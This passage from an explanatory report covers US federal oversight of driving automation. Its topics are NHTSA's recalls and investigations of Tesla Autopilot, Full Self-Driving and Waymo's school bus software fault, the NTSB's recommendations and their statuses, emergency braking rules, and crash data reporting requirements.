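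NHTSA therefore rarely uses its power to order a recall, and most recalls are formally voluntary. The threat of an order still puts pressure on manufacturers, since a company that fights a recall risks years of publicity about an alleged defect. But a negotiated recall lets the manufacturer describe the defect and propose the remedy.

### Demanding information

NHTSA can demand detailed internal records from companies. On 2 July 2026, it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests about how Full Self-Driving (Supervised) copes with poor visibility, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for crash videos, samples of training data, the software's rates of missed and false detections, and internal messages about an earlier Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing radar from its cars in 2021.

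The agency also asked why Tesla had changed its warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Another request listed 15 public statements by Tesla or Elon Musk. In one, Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked whether he could text while using the system. NHTSA asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system had. Such statements can bear on whether Tesla should have foreseen misuse.

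If a company fails to answer fully and on time, the government can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that cap. If NHTSA counted all 24 requests as separate violations, it would take about seven months. The government can also ask a court to compel an answer.

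Actual penalties for automated driving have been much smaller. In 2024, Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million for giving NHTSA incomplete reports of a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Autopilot: a recall and a query about the remedy

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In June 2022, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the aim was to analyse crashes, test vehicles and assess how Tesla kept drivers engaged.

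NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. This evidence is much broader than that from the NTSB's handful of Autopilot cases, though many of the 956 crash files lacked the data to show what had happened.

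NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Recall 23V838 covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse in some circumstances, but did not agree with all of NHTSA's analysis. Its software update made some warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers who used automatic steering off the highway.

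Four and a half months later, after seeing further crashes and running its own tests, NHTSA opened a recall query covering all of the same vehicles. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency said it would consider misuse, confusion about which mode the car was in, and use in places the system was not designed for.

Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today. Tesla also issued later updates that seemed to address NHTSA's concerns, but did not make them part of the recall. Drivers inclined to misuse Autopilot seem unlikely to opt in to a restriction on it, so the opt-in part of the remedy was weakest for the drivers who most needed it.

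According to Fortune (2024), NHTSA told Tesla in May 2024 that it could find no difference between the warnings to pay attention before and after the update. It also asked how Tesla had used evidence about human behaviour to test the remedy. Koopman, the safety engineer, said that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". Koopman was inferring Tesla's motive, but NHTSA's comparison supports his complaint about the result.

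By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. The recall query was still open in late 2025, a year and a half after it began.

### Full Self-Driving: traffic laws and poor visibility

Tesla first recalled Full Self-Driving in early 2022, because its engineers had designed the beta software to roll through stop signs at low speed. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and an update disabled the feature. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the beta after NHTSA found that the system could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without fully stopping at a stop sign, or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla again issued a software update as the remedy.

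Some of the later complaints resemble the defect in that recall. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports described cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Others described cars that went straight from a turn-only lane.

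Several of the red-light incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators might be able to reproduce the fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem there. Fixing the problem at one intersection would not show that the software reads similar signals correctly elsewhere.

NHTSA accepted that the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. It therefore focused on whether the car acted so unexpectedly that the driver had no chance to intervene. Some cars had stopped at a red light and then set off while it was still red, when the driver had good reason to relax because the car had just stopped correctly.

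By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have prevented it, and the number of miles drivers had covered with the system engaged. Without that mileage, nobody can say whether 58 incidents among nearly three million vehicles is a high rate.

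The inquiry into poor visibility is further along. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The number of vehicles under investigation grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

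The alleged defect is in the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes further crashes, found in Tesla's responses, in which the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

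The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

NHTSA also thinks crashes may have been under-reported for part of the period, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether the system warns drivers early enough to respond, and how Tesla's updates had changed the system's performance.

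### Waymo: a fix and the incidents that followed

Waymo had recalled its software at least three times before the school bus problem. It issued recalls in February 2024, after two collisions with the same towed pickup truck, and that June, after a crash into a utility pole. In May 2025, it recalled software that could let its cars hit gates and chains.

The school bus inquiry began on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA reported that the car passed close to children getting off and had nobody in it to intervene. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week.

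In its recall report, Waymo traced the violations to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the change, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

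NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out the fix ahead of the normal release |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive it |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
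| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025). She also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. The counts may differ because not every documented violation leads to a citation, but some of the other violations may have had different causes that the fix did not address.

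When Waymo announced the recall, it described the filing as a mark of high safety standards and said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Cars with a good overall record can still have a specific fault. Drivers stop for school buses because children may run into the road, and a car that doesn't stop risks hitting a child even if it has passed many buses without hitting anyone.

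Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. The query replaced the earlier preliminary evaluation.

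Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes this reply and reports that NHTSA's public summary withholds the total number of incidents as confidential. The public therefore knows that most of the incidents came after the fix, but not how many.

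Waymo's reply is consistent with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. The reply would be stronger if it included how often Waymo's cars had met stopped school buses since then. Schools close for much of the summer, and the police do not see every violation. If the cars had illegally passed one in every 1,000 stopped buses, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

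The remote assistant's mistake in Austin on 12 January suggests why one update may not have been enough. That mistake differed from the failure in the recall report, and new prediction software could not have corrected it.

NHTSA has a separate inquiry into the Santa Monica collision. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV at drop-off time and had minor injuries. A crossing guard and other children were nearby. An attentive human driver might also have hit the child, so the inquiry is likely to focus on how cautiously the car should have approached.

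### Fewer people to investigate

NHTSA took on much of this work with a smaller staff. In February 2025, it dismissed about 4 per cent of its employees. According to press reports, these included three of the roughly seven people in its office for automation safety. Many more employees then accepted government incentives to leave. The agency's staff shrank by more than a quarter, from 772 to about 555, according to press reports in mid-2025.

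It is hard to tell how much the cuts have delayed investigations, because NHTSA was already slow with a larger staff. The poor-visibility inquiry took 17 months to move from its first stage to its second. But the Autopilot inquiry took 28 months to lead to a recall before any of the cuts, and the unexpected-braking inquiry was already three years old when the cuts began. The smaller staff now has to study the internal records of several software companies at once.

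### Does recall law suit software that keeps changing?

Musk has called the word "recall" "anachronistic" when applied to an over-the-air update. Many owners learn of such a recall only after their car has installed the new software. Tesla reached nearly 99 per cent of the cars in its Autopilot recall, whereas conventional recalls commonly leave a quarter or more of the vehicles unrepaired because owners never make an appointment.

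Waymo was faster still, updating its whole affected fleet within 18 days of deciding to and within eight weeks of the first known violation. No manufacturer could replace a faulty brake part in thousands of cars that quickly. If a regulator had insisted on approving the fix first, children might have been at greater risk while it studied the software.

The legal process was not the reason for that speed, however, since Waymo filed its recall 23 days after the last car had received the update. By then, the filing mainly served to record the fault, its cause and the number of vehicles, and to give NHTSA a remedy it could later question. Tesla had avoided such a record in September 2021 by not filing a recall when it sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights. NHTSA asked why, and reminded the company that it must file one when an update fixes a safety defect.

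Software updates can also spread a defect quickly. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses were running software the company had installed only weeks before. Neither self-certification nor recall law gave NHTSA a reason to examine that release before the cars used it around children. A single approval at the time of sale would not have helped either, because the fault came with a later update. NHTSA would have had to review each significant update, which would take far more software specialists than it has.

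The delay is longer when a company disputes the defect. More than two years after the fatal crash in poor visibility, NHTSA was still investigating, and Tesla had changed the software several times. Tesla had announced a way of processing camera images that it said eliminated the effects of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it. By the time NHTSA finishes such an investigation, few cars may still run the version it analyzed.

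Recall law works best for a narrow fault that engineers can reproduce, such as software that its designers allowed to roll through stop signs. It is much less suited to claims that drivers trust a system too much or that software drives badly in general. NHTSA has no standard for judging remedies for these broader problems, so it must argue with the manufacturer about how much improvement is enough.

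NHTSA could reduce this weakness without approving software in advance. In its recall report, Waymo said only that it had deployed the fix after "successful validation", and did not describe the tests or their results. NHTSA could require manufacturers to give the tests, their results and the failure rate before the update in every software recall report, and to report the rate again some months later. It asked Tesla for similar figures in July 2026, but only after nine crashes and nearly two years of investigation.

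## What happens to the NTSB's recommendations?

The NTSB has been asking for federal rules on driving automation since 2017. Manufacturers have adopted some of the safeguards it wanted, but the Department of Transportation and NHTSA have adopted few of the rules. In March 2026, the Board closed three of its 2017 recommendations as failures and issued a new one to replace them.

### How a recommendation works

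The Board addresses each recommendation to whoever it thinks can best fix the problem. In automation cases, recipients have included federal agencies, carmakers, Uber, the state of Arizona and SAE International. Each recommendation's number shows the mode of transport and the year, so H-17-37 is a highway recommendation from 2017.

Only the Secretary of Transportation is legally required to respond to the NTSB's recommendations. Under Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The response must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and explain any refusal. NHTSA, which is part of the department, also responds to the NTSB in writing.

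The section sets no penalty for missing the timetable. Until 2024, the Secretary also had to report to Congress each year on the regulatory status of recommendations. Congress repealed that duty, and the remaining annual report covers only airlines.

Manufacturers do not have to reply. The NTSB asks them to answer within 90 days and, according to NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, to send an update at least once a year. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal in 2020 that most recipients meet the 90-day request. The agency publishes the replies, and in its letter to Ford about the 2026 recommendations, it warned that it would treat an answer marked confidential as no answer (NTSB, 2026). Outsiders can therefore check what a company has promised, but a company may be reluctant to describe an unreleased design in a public letter.

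The Board then gives each recommendation a status. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines the main labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and is waiting for an answer |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans action that would satisfy the recommendation once complete |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the Board wants it to reconsider |
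| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the Board asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has achieved the same aim in another way |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees or has taken too long, and the Board has stopped pressing |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the Board that the request was mistaken or unnecessary |

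The Board adds "Superseded" when it replaces an open recommendation with a newer one.

### The record on automation

The table gives the status of the main automation recommendations. Most of the statuses come from the NTSB's 31 March 2026 report on the Ford crashes. Those marked 2021 come from a list that the NTSB (2021) attached to a letter to NHTSA that February.

| Number | Addressee | Request | Reply or action | Status |
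|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash | Preferred voluntary compliance until industry agreed on the data | Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that manufacturers confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions | Had no plans to do so | Open—Unacceptable Response (2021) |
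| H-17-39, H-17-40 | NHTSA | Make sure cars record those data, and require reports of crashes and miles driven | Required crash reports from 2021, but not the recording | Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-17-41 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo, Tesla | Confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Five described their measures; Tesla rejected the idea | Open—Acceptable Response for five, Open—Unacceptable Response for Tesla (2021) |
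| H-17-42 | The same six | Detect more effectively whether the driver is engaged | Five replied; Tesla had sent no formal reply by late 2021 | Open—Acceptable Response for five, Open—Unacceptable Response for one |
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require safety self-assessments from companies testing an ADS on public roads | Kept them voluntary | Open—Unacceptable Response (2021) |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments | Set up no evaluation | Open—Unacceptable Response (2021) |
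| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop driver monitoring standards with SAE | Continued its research | Closed—Acceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets those standards | Set no requirement | Closed—Acceptable Action/Superseded |
| H-20-7 | SAE International | Develop the standards with NHTSA | None | Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received |
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Await Response on issue |
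| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Await Response on issue |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require Level 2 cars to record how the system was working | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Unacceptable Response on issue |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require effective driver monitoring in Level 2 cars | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Await Response on issue |
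| H-26-5 | Ford | Improve driver monitoring in new vehicles | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Await Response on issue |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding | Requested by 13 July 2026 | Open—Await Response on issue |

The labels can make progress look greater than it is. "Open—Acceptable Response" means that a recipient has a suitable plan, so the five carmakers with that status on H-17-42 had still not satisfied the Board more than eight years after it wrote to them. H-20-3 and H-20-4 have "acceptable" in their final status because the Board gave NHTSA credit for its continuing research, although the United States still has no driver monitoring standard.

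In 2025, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable across all modes of transport, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In the Ford report, it closed four of six automation recommendations as unacceptable. If the agency counts closures like H-20-3 as successes, its reported success rate includes some recommendations that nobody carried out.

The NTSB normally labels a new recommendation "Open—Await Response", but it classed the response to H-26-3 as unacceptable in the same report that introduced the recommendation, apparently carrying forward its judgement on the 2017 data requests. The department had planned in late 2024 to seek comment on adding automation data to event data recorders, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

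### The six recommendations of 2026

In H-26-4, the most specific of its new requests to NHTSA, the Board asked for a driver monitoring system that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. The system would also have to repeat its alerts often enough to limit how long a driver looks away. The first two requirements correspond to the weaknesses investigators found in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In H-26-5, the Board asked Ford to make the same changes without waiting for a rule.

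In recommendation H-26-6, the Board asked Ford to require that emergency braking be enabled whenever BlueCruise is on, and to let its speed-limit feature exceed the limit only by amounts suited to the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles. Ford could accept them in full and still leave the old monitoring in the Mustang Mach-Es already on the road, even if a software update could change it. Only NHTSA could require Ford to fix those cars, through a recall.

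The Board asked the Department of Transportation for nonbinding guidelines on how Level 2 systems work with other safety features, how design can keep drivers engaged, and how fast a car should be able to go while the system is on. BlueCruise worked at up to 113 mph when the driver kept a hand on the wheel, a limit the NTSB called "clearly excessive".

The NTSB's request for guidelines is modest, given that it told NHTSA in 2021 that voluntary guidance let manufacturers define safety for themselves. Guidelines are also easier to obtain, because the department would not have to write a legally enforceable test. The Board modeled its request on NHTSA's 2013 guidance on distraction from in-car screens, which the industry came to accept. That guidance has limits too, since it recommends a maximum of two seconds for any single glance away from the road, and each of the San Antonio driver's last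 three glances at the screen was shorter than that.

### Automatic emergency braking: from request to standard

Automatic emergency braking is the best example of a technology that the NTSB requested and NHTSA later required. In 1995, the Board asked the Department of Transportation to test collision warnings in commercial fleets. It closed that request in 1999 and classified the department's response as unacceptable because little had happened. In 2015, it asked manufacturers to make collision avoidance systems, including at least a warning, standard on all new vehicles. It also asked NHTSA to rate these systems and test them at high speeds.

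The following year, NHTSA and IIHS persuaded 20 carmakers to promise emergency braking on at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met the last target, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The performance standard was very low, since a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes had emergency braking, but it did not activate in either.

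NHTSA's standard, FMVSS 127, requires much more. Cars must avoid stopped vehicles at highway speed and pedestrians at up to about 45 mph, including in the dark. Congress ordered a braking standard in the 2021 infrastructure act, and NHTSA issued this one in May 2024. In November 2024, the agency made small corrections and denied most of the changes petitioners wanted, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington. That case is on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

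On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. The deadline for large carmakers would move from September 2029 to September 2031, and small ones would have until September 2032. The change is not final, so the 2029 deadline still applies. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

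Ford had told the NTSB much the same about its own sensors, so the technical difficulty is real. But NHTSA tested cars built about four years before the 2029 deadline, by companies that did not yet have to meet the standard. The results show how much work remained, but they are weaker evidence that manufacturers could not finish it in time. NHTSA also asked for comments on whether the standard is practicable and on the danger of unexpected braking, and those comments could lead it to weaken the requirements as well as delay them.

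Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay", according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the delay especially hard to understand when the department was speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. Drivers of Level 2 cars have reason to share the concern, because the two Ford crashes happened at high speed and in darkness, the same conditions in which the 2025 models failed.

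The Board deserves some of the credit for FMVSS 127, though nobody can say how much. It asked for automatic emergency braking early and pressed for tests at realistic speeds. But IIHS ratings also gave manufacturers a commercial reason to improve their systems, and Congress ordered NHTSA to act. When NHTSA proposed the higher test speeds in 2023, it relied on its own research from 2020.

Changes to vehicle safety ratings have also been slow. In 2015, the Board asked NHTSA to include collision avoidance in its five-star rating programme. NHTSA planned to update the programme's emergency braking tests for 2026 models, but postponed the change to 2027 models after carmakers complained that it had not published some test procedures (Shepardson, 2025).

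### Did the recommendations change Ford or Tesla?

Ford built in two safeguards that the Board had requested from other companies. It limited hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Ford did not yet make Level 2 cars in 2017, so the Board had not written to it that year.

Ford may have read those recommendations, but it had other reasons to adopt the same features. A hands-free system cannot judge a driver's attention by force on the steering wheel, so it needs something like a camera. General Motors had also announced Super Cruise, a hands-free system with a driver camera and limited to mapped highways, in April 2017, five months before the Board made its requests. Ford did not apply the road restriction to the hands-on version of BlueCruise.

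Tesla's case shows more clearly what happens to the recommendations, because the NTSB wrote to the company directly. By February 2020, Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had explained how their driver-assistance systems kept drivers engaged, but Tesla had sent nothing to the NTSB officials who track replies, according to Claims Journal. Tesla still had not officially responded when NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to the company in 2021, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

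The company had told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate were "not applicable" to Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. The crashes in Williston and Delray Beach weaken this argument, because they suggest that drivers cannot reliably judge a system's weaknesses.

Tesla changed Autopilot more substantially after pressure from NHTSA. The 2023 recall, which added checks off the highway, partly met what the Board had wanted since 2017. The Board may have contributed indirectly, since in February 2020 it had asked NHTSA in recommendation H-20-2 to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk.

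NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation 18 months after that request and examined many of the same questions. It might well have investigated anyway because of the crashes into emergency vehicles. But the Board's earlier findings had at least described the problem of misuse, which NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation had not pursued thoroughly. By March 2026, the Board had classified NHTSA's response to H-20-2 as acceptable, though the recommendation was still open.

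### Why NHTSA declines or delays

NHTSA has a harder task than the Board. The Board can ask for a system that minimises "automation complacency", but NHTSA would have to turn that into an objective test. It would need to define attention, choose how long a driver may look away, and make sure the test works for drivers of different heights and those wearing sunglasses.

Progress on such a test has been slow. NHTSA told the Board's staff in July 2025 that SAE had shown little interest in writing monitoring standards, but that the agency had enough expertise to develop them alone. NHTSA presented early results of its research that November.

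According to the NTSB, the European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must track the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation, so the rule is broader than H-26-4, which would cover only cars with Level 2. Euro NCAP, which rates cars but cannot ban them, sets more detailed tests for its top ratings. A car must warn drivers who look away for more than three seconds, whereas Ford allowed five, and must detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. These tests weaken the argument that nobody can measure attention objectively. They do not show how many crashes the systems prevent, and the European rule has covered all new cars too briefly to tell.

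Estimates of lives saved matter because presidents have long required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. The Board must summarise the evidence behind a recommendation, including any benefits found in outside studies it used, but it does not have to estimate its cost. In 2019, NHTSA cited limited resources when it abandoned a plan to require event data recorders. More than 99 per cent of new light vehicles already had one, so the agency thought a mandate would achieve too little to justify the work.

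That reasoning works less well for automation data. Without consistent records of when Level 2 systems were on, NHTSA will struggle to estimate how many crashes better monitoring would prevent. The Board asked for those records in 2017. NHTSA (2018) replied that it preferred voluntary compliance until the industry agreed on what to record. It thus treated the lack of industry agreement as a reason not to require data that could justify other rules.

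NHTSA has also asked for time to finish its research. After the Mountain View crash, the Board wanted it to test emergency braking against more kinds of obstacles. NHTSA (2020) described planned work on tests at night and tests with cyclists and motorcyclists, and said it might consider adding them to its ratings afterwards. Research can prevent a bad rule, but when it is open-ended, the Board does not know when to expect a decision.

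Even a legal deadline has not made NHTSA act on time. In 2022 the Board recommended that all new vehicles have technology to stop or limit driving by people impaired by alcohol, and it repeated the recommendation after the Philadelphia crash. Congress had already ordered a final rule on impaired driving technology by November 2024. NHTSA published an early request for comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. In a 2025 regulatory agenda, it expected to finish analysing them by November 2026, two years after the deadline, and gave no date for a proposal. A recommendation alone is therefore unlikely to make NHTSA act faster.

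For Level 2 systems, NHTSA's main alternative to new rules has been defect enforcement. It told the NTSB that it had "no current plans" for a way to verify where manufacturers let these systems operate, and that it would act if a system failed to perform as designed. The NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The Autopilot recall came more than seven years after the Williston crash, though NHTSA could reply that enforcement eventually got Tesla to act when recommendations had not. In the Williston crash, Autopilot had performed as designed when it let the driver use it on an unsuitable road.

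## What crash data do federal investigators and regulators receive?

Federal agencies depend on manufacturers for most of what they learn about crashes involving driving automation. A car may store crash records in several computers and send other data to its maker. Federal rules set the contents of only one of these records and do not require that record to include anything about the automation. NHTSA also relies largely on companies to report that crashes have happened.

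### The event data recorder

An event data recorder stores readings from the seconds around a crash, usually in the computer that controls the airbags. Nearly all new cars have one, and these recorders must meet a federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563. The required readings include the car's speed, accelerator and brake use, the change in speed during impact, whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the airbags deployed.

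In December 2024, NHTSA amended Part 563 to lengthen the recording before a crash from five seconds to 20 and to raise its frequency from two readings a second to ten. A 20-second recording would have included the moment of the last alert to the Ford driver in San Antonio, but the rule would still not have required the recorder to store the alert or whether BlueCruise was on.

European rules go further. According to the NTSB, they have required recorders in new models to store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2022, and recorders in all new cars to do so since July 2024. The rules cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, the two components of partial automation, though they do not name partial automation itself.

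Part 563 requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so police and private crash experts can retrieve the data without the manufacturer's help. But under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need that person's consent or a court's authorisation to access them. The NTSB and NHTSA do not need this permission for their own investigations, provided they do not disclose the owner's identity with the data.

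### The other records in and beyond the car

The most useful evidence about automation is usually in records that Part 563 does not cover. Those records can vary widely, even between cars of the same model and year, as the two Ford investigations show.

| Record | What it held | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | The readings Part 563 requires, and a few about emergency braking | Anyone with the commercial tool and legal permission |
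| BlueCruise computer | Nothing from San Antonio; two seconds before the Philadelphia impact, with very low-resolution images of the road | Investigators with Ford's help |
| Driver monitoring computer | Where each driver looked in the last five seconds | Ford, with a special tool from the camera system's supplier |
| Continuous BlueCruise data sent to Ford | The San Antonio trip until five and a half minutes before the crash; nothing from the Philadelphia trip | Ford |
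| Other data sent to Ford | The alerts to each driver in the last 30 seconds | Ford |

Ford suggested that the BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car had lost power before it could save its data, but police photographs and video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had some power. The NTSB never established why the recording failed. It said that without Ford's help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either crash.

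The law on access to these other records is less clear. The Driver Privacy Act uses Part 563's definition of an event data recorder, which excludes audio and video, so the act does not protect camera images. The act may not cover a separate automation computer either. Police who want such records from a car usually seek the owner's consent or a warrant. If the manufacturer holds the records, police may need a subpoena or a warrant unless the company provides them voluntarily. The NTSB can use its subpoena power and its authority to obtain data, and NHTSA can order the company to answer its information requests.

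Police with legal access to a car's crash data may still be unable to check the company's interpretation of it. Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, has filed public-records requests asking whether police investigating several fatal Tesla crashes received the cars' raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of it.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA created the Standing General Order in 2021 because it had no prompt and consistent source of reports on crashes involving driving automation. Its older early-warning system collects reports of deaths and injuries only quarterly, and those reports do not identify cars with Level 2 systems or an ADS. The order is still the only national requirement to report crashes involving driving automation, according to IIHS (2026).

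NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, applies to 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators, but not to individual drivers. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash meets one of the thresholds below.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
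|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the results above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

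These definitions are broad. The injured person or the deployed airbag may be in another vehicle. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly contributed to a collision between two other vehicles. A system also counts as "engaged" if someone tried to switch it on and the car rejected the attempt. A report therefore establishes that the system was on, or that someone tried to use it, shortly before the crash, but not that the system caused the crash.

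The deadlines run from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. If it later receives materially different information about certain details, such as the severity of an injury, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

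Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA then extended the reporting deadline to five days and dropped the ten-day update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about the most notable crashes.

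NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, so Level 2 totals from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes still lists towing as a Level 2 threshold, but the order now applies it only to an ADS. For an ADS, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and caused little damage.

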